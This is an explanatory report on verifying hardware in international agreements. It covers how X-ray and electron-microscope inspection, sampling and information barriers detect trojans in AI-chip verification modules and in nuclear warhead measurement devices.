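**X-ray ptychography** records how an X-ray beam scatters from many overlapping spots on a chip, and a computer turns the patterns into a detailed image. *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) cites three-dimensional images of chips with a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes work by Holler and colleagues, who reached 18.9 nanometres on chips made with 16-nanometre technology. *Using a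 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best resolution was 4 nanometres by 2024.

That is sharp enough for even the newest chips. The names of manufacturing generations no longer correspond to real distances, and Flashbots notes that the finest wires on a "2-nanometre" chip are spaced about 20 nanometres apart. The difficulty is access and speed. The best results need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, and few exist. Huang adds that someone could tamper with a chip on its way to the synchrotron or back.

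Laboratory equipment is more accessible but much slower at a given level of detail. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US standards agency NIST, imaged part of a chip made with old 130-nanometre technology at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. They covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, and think two hours would have been enough. Their previous detector would have needed about 240 hours. At 10 hours per region, imaging one square millimetre of the same circuit would take more than three years. At two hours per region, it would take most of a year.

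Preparing a chip for X-ray imaging can stop it from working, even though papers often describe the imaging as non-destructive. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip to six circuit layers and coated the back with platinum. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), which describes a similar laboratory approach, says that the chip stops working during preparation. It calls the approach non-destructive because researchers can repeat the measurement. That would help two states check each other's findings, but neither could use the chip afterwards.

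### Taking the chip apart

A scanning electron microscope can show the individual transistors of modern chips, but it images only the surface, so inspectors have to etch or polish away whatever covers the part they want to see.

The most useful public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, which team member Thorben Moos had designed for earlier research. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, creating 40 small differences between the files and the chips, as if a factory had departed from the design.

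The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, they took several thousand images of the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells. Software compared each cell with the one in the design.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

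Of the 40 changes, 24 replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues later searched the same images for these 24 using a new method that compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

| Manufacturing generation | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
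|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods because the methods tend to fail for different reasons.

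The perfect score at 28 nanometres offers limited reassurance because the 2023 team had not picked replacements that closely resembled the original cells. Dorschel and colleagues also tested how well software could detect swaps between the most similar cells. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions had matching via patterns, and both the old and new methods missed most swaps within these pairs, which are the swaps an attacker who knew the cell library would choose from.

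Puschner's team had hoped that better microscopes and a clean room would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues agree that better images would reduce errors but not solve the problem, because the cells look too similar. They expect the problem to be worse in newer generations. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only one 28-nanometre library. Leading AI chips are several generations newer than anything in either study.

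A cooperative designer can partly remedy this by excluding the nine cell types in those five pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did so in a 28-nanometre design, its area increased by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A factory could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Two states could easily add such a rule to the specification of a verification module.

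A module would also be much easier to check than an AI chip. The 2023 study had roughly one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a module with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms, which people could review by hand, while a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. These counts exclude the wiring above the cells, because the two studies covered only the lowest layers. Inspectors would need more images to find a trojan that changed only the upper wiring.

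### Making doping visible

Sugawara and colleagues used an effect called passive voltage contrast to reveal the kind of doping changes that Becker and colleagues had expected microscopes to miss. An electron microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface, leaving the surface positively charged. Replacement electrons flow in more easily where a metal contact connects to a large conducting region, and those contacts look brighter. Doping determines the size of that region, so changing the doping changes how bright the contact looks.

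The researchers tested this on a 180-nanometre chip with an array of 100 cells whose functions depended only on doping. They polished the chip down to its contacts and could distinguish all four combinations of doping in the images. But this needs higher magnification and up to 16 times as many images. They estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 images at ordinary magnification, so checking its doping could take more than 1,200.

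These results contradict Huang, who still wrote in 2023 that doping changes would be invisible to electron microscopes. But Sugawara and colleagues used a small array on an old type of chip, and Dorschel and colleagues expect equally good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to take. Doping trojans are therefore visible in principle, but no one has yet demonstrated a way for inspectors to look for them throughout an advanced chip.

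### A matching chip can still have a dishonest design

These imaging results all concern whether the silicon matches the layout, and Puschner's team and Dorschel's both assumed that the layout was trustworthy. A state that distrusts the designer also needs proof that the layout contains no backdoor.

Together, the two proofs involve three steps:

1. Inspectors compare images of the chip with the layout file.
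2. They check that the layout implements the engineers' description of the circuit and nothing else.
3. They study the description and judge whether any part of it is a backdoor.

The first step proves that the factory followed the layout. Proving that the layout has no backdoor also requires the other two. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the description as an open research problem. The third step is the hardest to automate. A chip with a faithful copy of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator suspected of having a backdoor, could pass the first two steps.

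Inspectors would also need files that companies guard closely. A factory such as TSMC gives its customers a library of standard cells and rules for using them. According to Flashbots, factories' confidentiality agreements also cover the layouts that customers make with these libraries. Nvidia therefore could not freely give Chinese inspectors its layout. It would also have good reason to refuse, because a rival could learn from the layout how to copy the chip, which American export controls are meant to prevent. Huawei and SMIC would have similar concerns about American inspectors.

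Flashbots suggests that a factory could let a small committee see the files and announce only whether a chip matches them. But a suspicious state would have little reason to accept the factory's choice of committee. Software could instead make the comparison inside a protected area of a processor. That would hide the files from the inspectors, but they would have to trust the processor, and university researchers have broken such protections with cheap equipment. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for this trust, but Flashbots warns that they might need too much computing power.

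A factory might also object to the images, since they reveal much of what the layout would. Flashbots worries that leading factories could refuse to work with designers who allowed this kind of inspection. Factories should resist inspection of verification modules less than inspection of AI chips, because states could have the modules made on older production lines whose secrets are worth less.

### How many doctored chips would a sample catch?

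Inspectors cannot delayer every chip that a data centre needs, so their chance of finding a trojan depends on how many chips contain it. Suppose that there are *n* doctored chips and that inspectors select each chip for delayering with probability *p*. One doctored chip escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore:

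1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in every thousand finished devices and imaging some or all of that sample in detail. They give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the probability that the sample contains no doctored devices. Their example correctly gives a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one doctored device if there are 1,000 of them.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every trojan in the chips they delayer. If they recognise it with probability *q*, each doctored chip gives them a chance of *pq*, and the chance of catching at least one becomes:

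1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

The 2023 team found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres, so *q* = 0.5 is a useful illustration. With one chip in a thousand selected, the results are:

| Doctored chips | Chance of catching at least one with perfect imaging | Chance if imaging finds half of the trojans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% |

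The last column is only accurate if the misses are random, as when dust covers part of an image. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors will miss the trojan for the same reason every time. *q* is then close to zero, and delayering more chips will not help much.

A sample of one in a thousand therefore has a good chance of exposing a host that doctors thousands of chips to hide a training run, but if only one module has been doctored to spy, the sample has just a 0.1 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of ten doctored modules, inspectors would need to delayer about 26 percent of the stock.

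Random delivery would improve these odds. Aarne and Petrie propose that each customer receive a random selection of devices, so that nobody can steer a doctored one to a particular place. Suppose a spy wants to get at least one doctored module into a data centre that will receive 10,000 of a million modules. With random delivery, the spy would have to doctor about 300 to be 95 percent sure of success. A sample of one in a thousand would then have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. That might deter a cautious government, though perhaps not one that valued the target highly.

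The cost of sampling depends on the device. Destroying one in a thousand of four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would waste $120 million. Verification modules would probably be much cheaper. Imaging would add to the cost. Dorschel and colleagues needed about 20 hours of computing on a laptop just to find the vias in their 28-nanometre images, not counting the work of preparing and photographing the chip. Imaging a few hundred small modules a year is affordable, but the largest chips would need far more images.

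### Problems with destroyed and replaced chips

A sample is evidence only about the batch it came from, and no chip in use can have been delayered. Huang calls this a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. If inspectors approve a batch in March and the host installs the modules in June, someone could replace some of them in between. A tamper-evident seal would make this harder. Infrared imaging in the data centre could also expose a crude replacement, but not one that keeps the same large blocks and alters only a few gates.

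Destroying the chip also makes it harder for inspectors to prove that they found a trojan. The host may accuse them of inventing the result or of delayering a different chip. The chip can no longer sign a message to prove its identity, because inspectors have destroyed the circuit that held its key. Another laboratory can confirm the finding on a second chip if the whole batch contains the same trojan, but if only a few chips contain it, there may be no second example.

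Workshop participants considered these problems in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* but did not fully solve them. They asked whether inspectors could stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, and whether a watermark could link the remains to a specific chip or manufacturer. They also suggested doing the analysis in public, as in some election recounts. For a treaty, engineers from both states could watch the delayering and each keep a copy of the images. That would make it hard to invent a finding, but the two sides might still disagree about whether an odd-looking cell was a trojan or a manufacturing fault.

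Inspectors could also miss a trojan because they were careless or bribed. The workshop notes suggest testing the inspectors by mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample. However, the manufacturer would have to make these chips, and if inspectors found a chip with a real trojan, it could claim it was one of the test chips. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to commit to a sealed list of the altered chips beforehand.

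### Combining the methods

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single technique is sufficient, and the published experiments support this. A sensible combination for a verification module would be functional tests and power measurements on every unit, infrared images before sealing, a ban on look-alike cells, and delayering of a random sample. Someone adding a trojan at the factory would then have to keep it small, inactive during tests and visually similar to the intended circuit.

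Such a combination is much weaker against a dishonest designer, whose trojan inspectors would have to find by studying the design.

Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral authorities to do the checking and companies to share data in ways that protect their secrets. This could ease the vendors' fears and make a false accusation less likely. But the United States and China would have to agree on who runs the laboratory, and each would want to know who supplied its microscopes and wrote its image-matching software.

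## Why is it hard for both sides to trust the same inspection device?

American weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the 1990s. An inspector who measures a warhead with an ordinary radiation detector can confirm that it is a warhead, but may also learn secrets about its design. The laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that process the secret measurements and release only an agreed result, often a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail".

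The host and the inspector need different assurances about the same device. The host uses certification to confirm that the device is safe and leaks no secrets. The inspector uses equipment authentication to confirm that it works as specified and gives true results.

Certification has to cover more than the displayed result. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of a detector that finishes counting sooner when the radiation is stronger. Anyone who timed the measurement could learn something about the warhead, even if the device showed only a green light.

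The inspector has the opposite difficulty, because the barrier also hides the evidence that would show whether the green light is correct. In *Warhead Confirmation*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MacArthur (2014) asks why inspectors should believe the lights when they cannot see the object, the measuring system or the data. The inspectors' main worry is a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the device work correctly during tests but give false results in real use. Tolk warns that performance tests will not detect one, so the inspector also has to look inside the device.

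### Last private access

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone, because the other could tamper with it, but only one side can be last. Suppose the inspector examines the device alone, finds nothing wrong and hands it to the host. The host takes it apart to look for hidden transmitters, and could install a hidden switch while doing so. If the inspector then asks to examine it alone again, the host has to worry about what the inspector might add.

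Arms-control specialists usually expect the host's concerns to prevail over the inspector's, because a leaked warhead design cannot be taken back. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, consider it most likely that the host would supply any device that measures sensitive items. The inspector would never have private access to the device just before it measured a sensitive item.

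Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* defines the supplier as the last party to have sole control of the equipment. If the host buys a commercial detector and keeps it until the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-supplied, whoever made it. This is a sensible rule for tampering, but it doesn't cover a backdoor that a chip's designer added before either state had the chip.

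### Who should supply the device?

| Supplier | Who gains confidence | Who loses confidence | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The host, which controls the device until the measurement | The inspector, who fears a hidden switch | Tests with known samples; private teardown of duplicate units |
| Inspector | The inspector, until the host examines the device | The host, which fears spying; then the inspector, who fears that the host tampered with it | Examination by the host; new tests if the device comes back |
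| Both together | Both, because each knows the design | Either side, if the other had the finished device alone | Comparison with reference copies; private teardown of duplicate units |

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia let inspectors supply their own equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses.

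Both sides could accept the equipment because it did little. It counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, so it could leak few secrets. The inspectors tested whether the detectors responded to a radioactive source but hardly examined the software in the counters.

Vavrek and colleagues propose a stronger check for equipment that the host has held alone. Before handing it over, the inspector runs a long series of measurements with randomly chosen settings and records the results. After the inspection, the inspector gets the equipment back and repeats the same series, which the host has never seen. The two sets of results will differ somewhat because radioactive decay is random, but a statistical test can show whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

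The researchers tested their method on a gamma-ray detector with two kinds of malicious software. One kind duplicated 10 percent of the detections during the hours when the host expected an inspection, so that a weapon missing 10 percent of its nuclear material would still look complete. The method detected both kinds. But an attacker could write software that deletes itself after the inspection, so the researchers suggest also running the second series beforehand, if the treaty allows it. The method also requires getting the equipment back, which a host is unlikely to allow after the equipment has measured a warhead.

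It can also help if the seller doesn't know what the parts are for. Tolk recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of enough processors and memory chips for the whole inspection programme, preferably from a single production lot. The NSA targeted shipments of routers, and blind buys would make it hard to do the same to inspection parts. They would not help if the manufacturer had put the same backdoor into every chip it sold.

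### Why the device cannot go home afterwards

Taking the device apart after use would be the obvious way to catch a hidden switch, but the host usually refuses because the device may still contain data from its measurements.

*Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) explains why an inspector can't examine a detector after it has measured a warhead. Before an inspection, the detector and its electronics contain no secrets, and both sides can test them freely. After the measurement, everything behind the information barrier is classified, and it stays classified after the warhead has gone. The inspector can no longer look inside, and even the manufacturer's repair staff would probably have to stay away.

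The researchers call this process irreversible and suggest designing as many parts as possible so that they can become unclassified again. A device could, for example, lose all its data when it is switched off. But the host would have to trust that the data was gone, and a device built for spying could keep a copy in a part that is supposed to be empty. It is safest for the host to keep the device or destroy it.

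A data centre operator would have the same reason to keep a verification module that had handled the code or internal values of a secret AI model.

### Choosing one unit out of ten

Random selection lets the inspector take apart copies of the device instead of the device itself. It could work like this:

1. The host examines ten supposedly identical units in private, then delivers them.
2. The inspector picks one for use, in a way the host cannot predict.
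3. The inspector takes the other nine home and takes them apart.
4. The chosen unit makes the secret measurement and stays with the host.

The host was the last to have private access to all ten units, so it can be confident that none will leak its secrets. The inspector can dismantle nine of them without time pressure or supervision.

If the host has altered one of the ten units, the inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it for use. Otherwise, it goes to the inspector's laboratory with the rest to be torn down. If the host has altered two or more, at least one will be among the nine torn down, so a perfectly reliable teardown is certain to expose the cheating.

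Real teardowns can miss things. Suppose that the host alters *k* of the ten units, and that the inspector recognises each altered unit in the laboratory with probability *q*. The host succeeds if an altered unit is in use and the inspector misses all the others, which has probability:

(*k*/10) × (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1)

| Altered units | Host's chance of success if teardown always works | If it works 90% of the time | If it works 50% of the time | If it works 20% of the time |
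|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005% | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | Less than 0.001% | 0.2% | 13% |

When teardown works more than half the time, the host does best by altering a single unit, though the host will probably still be caught. If it works less often than that, the host has a better chance by altering several units.

The formula also assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent, which they would not be if all ten units contained the same backdoor. Random selection therefore protects well against tampering with some of the units but poorly against a dishonest designer.

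Sacrificing nine units to laboratory testing for each one in use is also expensive. This may be reasonable for a few radiation detectors, but a data centre with 10,000 verification modules would need 90,000 more for the laboratory.

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection is not a complete solution. It gives inspectors more time and better access, but they must then ensure that nobody changes or swaps any unit after the selection. This is especially hard for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. They suggest building devices from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship, though inspectors could more easily lose track of very small ones.

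### A procedure for satisfying both sides at once

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, combine random selection with joint development. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The two sides develop the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several further copies.
3. The inspector randomly picks one copy for use and at least one to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares.
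4. The inspector examines the copies taken home, using any test they like.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

If both sides develop the device together, the inspector has a reference to compare the copies with, which it lacks when the host designs the device alone. Each side can also reject "black boxes", parts the other side supplies but will not fully explain.

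The more copies the inspector takes home to dismantle, the less likely the host is to get an altered one into use undetected. If there are ten copies and the inspector dismantles only one, a host that has altered five has a 28 percent chance that an altered copy goes into use while a clean one goes to the laboratory. If the inspector dismantles all nine copies that are not put into use, and the teardown is reliable, the host's best chance is 10 percent.

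The proposal assumes both governments are committed to the agreement and want the device to satisfy the other side. This is weaker than assuming neither will cheat, but it would still be a lot to expect of Washington and Beijing. The researchers give two reasons a host might cooperate. In a reciprocal treaty, the host will soon be the inspector, and either side can veto a device it does not trust.

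Random selection still poses practical problems. The host has to guard the copies between certification and inspection, and the inspector has to keep watch over the chosen copy inside a building the host controls. The researchers say that people often recommend random selection without understanding how it would work in practice, and that nobody has properly compared its cost with the confidence it adds. Joint development had been only partly demonstrated.

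Joint testing is also difficult because a realistic test needs several kilograms of the host's nuclear material. The host would probably know which sample was in the device and could use that knowledge to operate a hidden switch. An electronic signal generator could replace the sample, but it would not test the detectors themselves. The researchers knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow.

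### Why simple devices are easier to trust

According to Brotz, the host and the inspector each want to know that a device does everything they agreed on and nothing else. A device with fewer functions has fewer places to hide a transmitter or a switch.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron list 14 design principles, including simplicity, modular construction and complete documentation. Ten serve both sides. The host cares more that the device reveals no secrets when it fails and keeps none when switched off. The inspector cares more about protection from unauthorised access and features that reveal tampering, since the device is on the host's territory.

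Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, accept that a device may have to perform less well so that inspectors can check it. They would consider an older processor instead of a faster one with many unnecessary features, and would disable any hardware the device does not use. They expect the cost of checking to rise steeply as the inspector demands more confidence, which can approach but never reach 100 percent.

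Even older digital chips may be too complicated for both sides to trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes an information barrier with analogue electronics, partly because nobody can yet fully inspect digital circuits with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre.

However, simple devices can perform only simple checks. A neutron counter was enough for New START because inspectors mostly wanted to confirm that something was not nuclear. Checking that an object is a warhead, or what thousands of AI chips have computed, takes more complicated measurements.

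### The charge of "security theatre"

Some specialists doubt that these procedures would stop a determined cheat. Johnston and Warner worked at Argonne National Laboratory, where they looked for ways to defeat security equipment. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they use "security theatre" to mean measures that look protective but do little against a real adversary.

They think engineers can build an information barrier that works reliably and protects the host's secrets. They are much less sure that it can convince inspectors when the host builds, controls and operates it, a problem they say "may not be solvable". They also think researchers have concentrated on software checks, encryption and hidden switches, although an attack on such a device would more likely take another form.

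Johnston and Warner also list 25 warning signs of security theatre, such as political pressure to deploy something quickly, developers who badly want it to work, and a lack of sceptical outsiders. They believe 17 of these apply or will probably apply to work on information barriers. Only six typically apply to the rule that two people must be present for sensitive nuclear work.

The scores are weak evidence because they are the authors' own judgements, and some of the signs would fit almost any ambitious disarmament project. The argument about a device that the host builds and operates is stronger because it doesn't depend on the checklist.

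The paper acknowledges that security theatre can build political support for a treaty and get inspectors into a facility, where they may learn a lot from talking to staff and looking around. It objects when governments mistake security theatre for real security. Its main remedy is to have sceptical people try to defeat a device early and repeatedly, while the designers can still change it.

The weapons laboratories do not appear to have published a direct reply, but their work answers part of the criticism. Tolk had already recommended in 2007 that all parties look for weaknesses in the equipment and that designers plan for inspection from the start. The 2012 proposal by MacArthur and colleagues would stop the host from designing the device alone, though the host would still control the building where it operates. Vavrek and colleagues called equipment authentication an open problem in 2024,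 which supports Johnston and Warner's main doubt.

### The same problem in a data centre

The AI verification paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* restates the dilemma for a device that stays in the host's data centre and records all traffic entering and leaving it. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the inspector must not be able to use the device to extract the host's secrets.

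This device is harder to certify than a warhead detector. A detector's red or green light reveals very little, but this device would have to handle millions of data packets a second and send the inspector a steady stream of hashes. The host would have to make sure that the stream contained only those hashes, which look random to anyone without the original data.

Equipment authentication is harder too, because the device would run continuously on the host's premises. It would handle secrets from its first day, so the host would then have good reason never to let the inspector take it away. Inspectors could still dismantle spare units, but not the ones in use.

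Taking apart samples of hardware is a demanding form of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme by Brundage and colleagues for auditing AI developers, which includes destructive testing only at the highest level. They consider the highest levels of assurance not yet feasible, for organisational and technical reasons.

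## Did information barriers for nuclear warheads win the trust of both sides?

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier to check warheads. American, Russian, British, Norwegian and Chinese laboratories have built them since the late 1980s, and in tests the devices could identify nuclear material without displaying anything secret. But nobody has convincingly shown how an inspector could be sure that a device in the host's custody was giving true results. Governments never had to solve this problem, because their treaties limited missiles and bombers and counted warheads only indirectly.

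### From radiation to a red or green light

Some information barriers check agreed properties of an object, called attributes. A measurement might go like this:

1. The host puts a sealed container in front of the detectors. Each isotope (variety) of plutonium or uranium emits gamma rays at its own energies. Plutonium also emits neutrons, often several at once.
2. Electronics inside a shielded enclosure convert the signals into secret numbers, such as the mass of plutonium and the share of each isotope.
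3. A processor in the enclosure compares these numbers with thresholds that both sides have agreed.
4. A green light goes on if the object passes every test, and a red one if it fails any.
5. The device deletes the measurements.

The Russian-built AVNG system tested for three attributes. It checked that plutonium was present, that there were more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material. An object with 3 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.06 would get a green light. The inspector would learn that the object met the thresholds, but not the exact mass or ratio.

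Other barriers compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a stored recording from a reference warhead. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. However, somebody has to store the secret recording safely, and the inspector needs to know that the reference warhead was real. One solution to the second problem is to pick the reference warhead at random from missiles already in service, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

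An information barrier can reveal a secret even if its only output is a single light. With a perfect barrier, seeing the result *Y* would not change the inspector's beliefs about a secret *X*, so p(*X* | *Y*) = p(*X*). In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out that this holds exactly only if *X* and *Y* are unrelated. They therefore measure the leak in bits, and assume that the inspector's earlier knowledge is whatever would make the leak largest.

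In one example, a genuine object contains caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to hide which, a secret of at most one bit. With one setting of the barrier, its light revealed nearly 0.8 bits. For instance, an inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine object with cobalt or a fake with yttrium could tell the two apart from the light. Accepting a narrower range of readings reduced the leak to very little, and the light still gave useful evidence about whether the object was genuine.

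### The devices that laboratories built

| Device | Builders | What it checked | Main test or stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | Three US national laboratories | Six attributes of plutonium | Demonstration to Russian officials at Los Alamos, August 2000 |
| Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) | Sandia National Laboratories, US | Match with a gamma-ray template | Tests on American weapons and components, around 2000 |
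| AVNG | Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF, with US support | Three attributes of plutonium | Demonstration to Russians and Americans at Sarov, June 2009 |
| UK–Norway barrier | British and Norwegian laboratories | Presence of a declared radioactive material | Mock dismantlement in Norway, June 2009 |
| Chinese system | Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry | Six attributes of plutonium | Completed in 2011 |

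Sandia developed TRIS between 1999 and 2001 from an earlier design by Brookhaven National Laboratory. It was tested at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. According to Yan and Glaser, TRIS reliably identified several types of weapon and component. A later version added a tamper-evident enclosure with a hard-to-copy tag made of reflective particles.

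A separate American study had already shown that the physics was sound. Fuller's *Verification on the Road to Zero* recounts that its teams measured more than 30 warheads and components at Pantex. They could clearly distinguish five types of warhead. They could also tell apart seven types of pit, the core of a warhead, except for two that were very similar. However, Americans were measuring their own weapons with their own equipment, so neither set of tests shows whether a rival would have believed the results.

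Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for ways to let the agency monitor weapons material whose form was still secret. VNIIEF designed a system for this, called AVNG, with support from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The system was unfinished when the initiative ended, but the two countries later agreed to complete it.

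At the 2009 demonstration in Sarov, the scientists used plutonium samples of several kilograms. They ran AVNG in an open mode and in the secure mode intended for classified objects. An open mode helps inspectors check that a device measures correctly, but it cannot rule out a hidden switch that works only in secure mode, and the Russian laboratory had designed both modes.

The Mayak storage facility in Russia might have used such a device, since the United States wanted evidence that the plutonium there had come from weapons. According to Yan and Glaser, Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms. This removed the need for an information barrier at Mayak, but also made it impossible to verify that the plutonium had been in warheads.

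American laboratories kept trying to make their devices easier to authenticate. A system built between 2005 and 2008 used commercial parts, bought anonymously and selected at random. Its designers replaced the battery-powered clock with two weak radioactive sources that decay at different rates, so there was one fewer electronic part to check.

### The UK–Norway exercise

Britain and Norway began working on a jointly designed barrier in 2007. Each country built one, with a germanium detector and a separate electronic unit made from standard commercial parts. Before use, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. After a measurement, every module except the data processor could still be available for checking. This design partly solves the problem that inspectors cannot take a device home after it has measured a warhead, because it confines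 secrets to a small part of the device.

The two countries tested both prototypes in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain playing "Luvania", a non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so nobody risked revealing a real design. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a positive result each time. Both teams ended with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

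That confidence is little evidence that equipment authentication would work, because the teams did not attempt it. Torland supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and everyone pretended that both sides had already authenticated and certified it. The two countries taking part are also close allies, and their teams became friendlier as the week went on. An American team inspecting a Chinese site would start with much less goodwill.

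The paper calls the barrier "not yet a deployable system". The barrier could confirm that the declared material was present, but not that the object was a bomb. A more convincing version would also have to check the plutonium's grade and mass, but the two governments noted that each new function was making the device more complicated. Several of the seals on the building also peeled off the painted walls.

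### A processor from before the problem existed

Another approach uses electronics too old for anybody to have sabotaged them for this purpose. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to hide a switch for cheating in warhead inspections decades later. Old 6502s can also be found around the world, so each side can buy its own.

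The 6502 has roughly 3,500 transistors, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions. The 6502's transistors are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope, so an inspector could compare the whole chip with published images of the design. Even a chip in an old package would need this check, because someone could manufacture a doctored chip today and put it in that package.

Even if the processor is vintage, the program or memory could contain a backdoor. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that vintage computers ease the authentication problem but do not remove it.

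### Proving a match without recording the secret

An information barrier collects secret information that must then be protected. In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting it. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

*Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) explains the principle with marbles. Suppose Alice has two cups with 37 marbles each and wants to show Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She prepares two buckets that she says contain the same number of marbles, in this case 63. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would count 100 whatever the original number was, so he learns only that the cups matched.

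If the cups hold 37 and 30 marbles, Alice could try to hide the difference by putting 63 in one bucket and 70 in the other. But Bob has a 50 percent chance of pairing the cups and buckets so that he counts 107 and 93 instead of 100 each. After five rounds, Alice's chance of being caught is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 percent.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors, and fewer get through where the object is thicker or denser. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring its total to an agreed number, such as 1,000. A detector that should receive 300 neutrons starts with 700. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use for the reference warhead and which for the object under test. If both objects match and the host has loaded the detectors honestly, every detector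 ends near 1,000 and no image appears.

The random variation in the counts could also reveal information about the object, so the host has to load the detectors with random numbers drawn from a Poisson distribution. The counts from the object also follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If their means add up to 1,000, the final count has the same distribution whether the object contributed an average of 300 or 600.

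The detectors need no electronics. They contain a gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. Since the final counts should contain no secrets, the inspector can examine the detectors afterwards. The host has an extra reason not to cheat, because a mismatch could produce an image of part of a secret design. An honest mistake in loading the detectors could reveal the same information.

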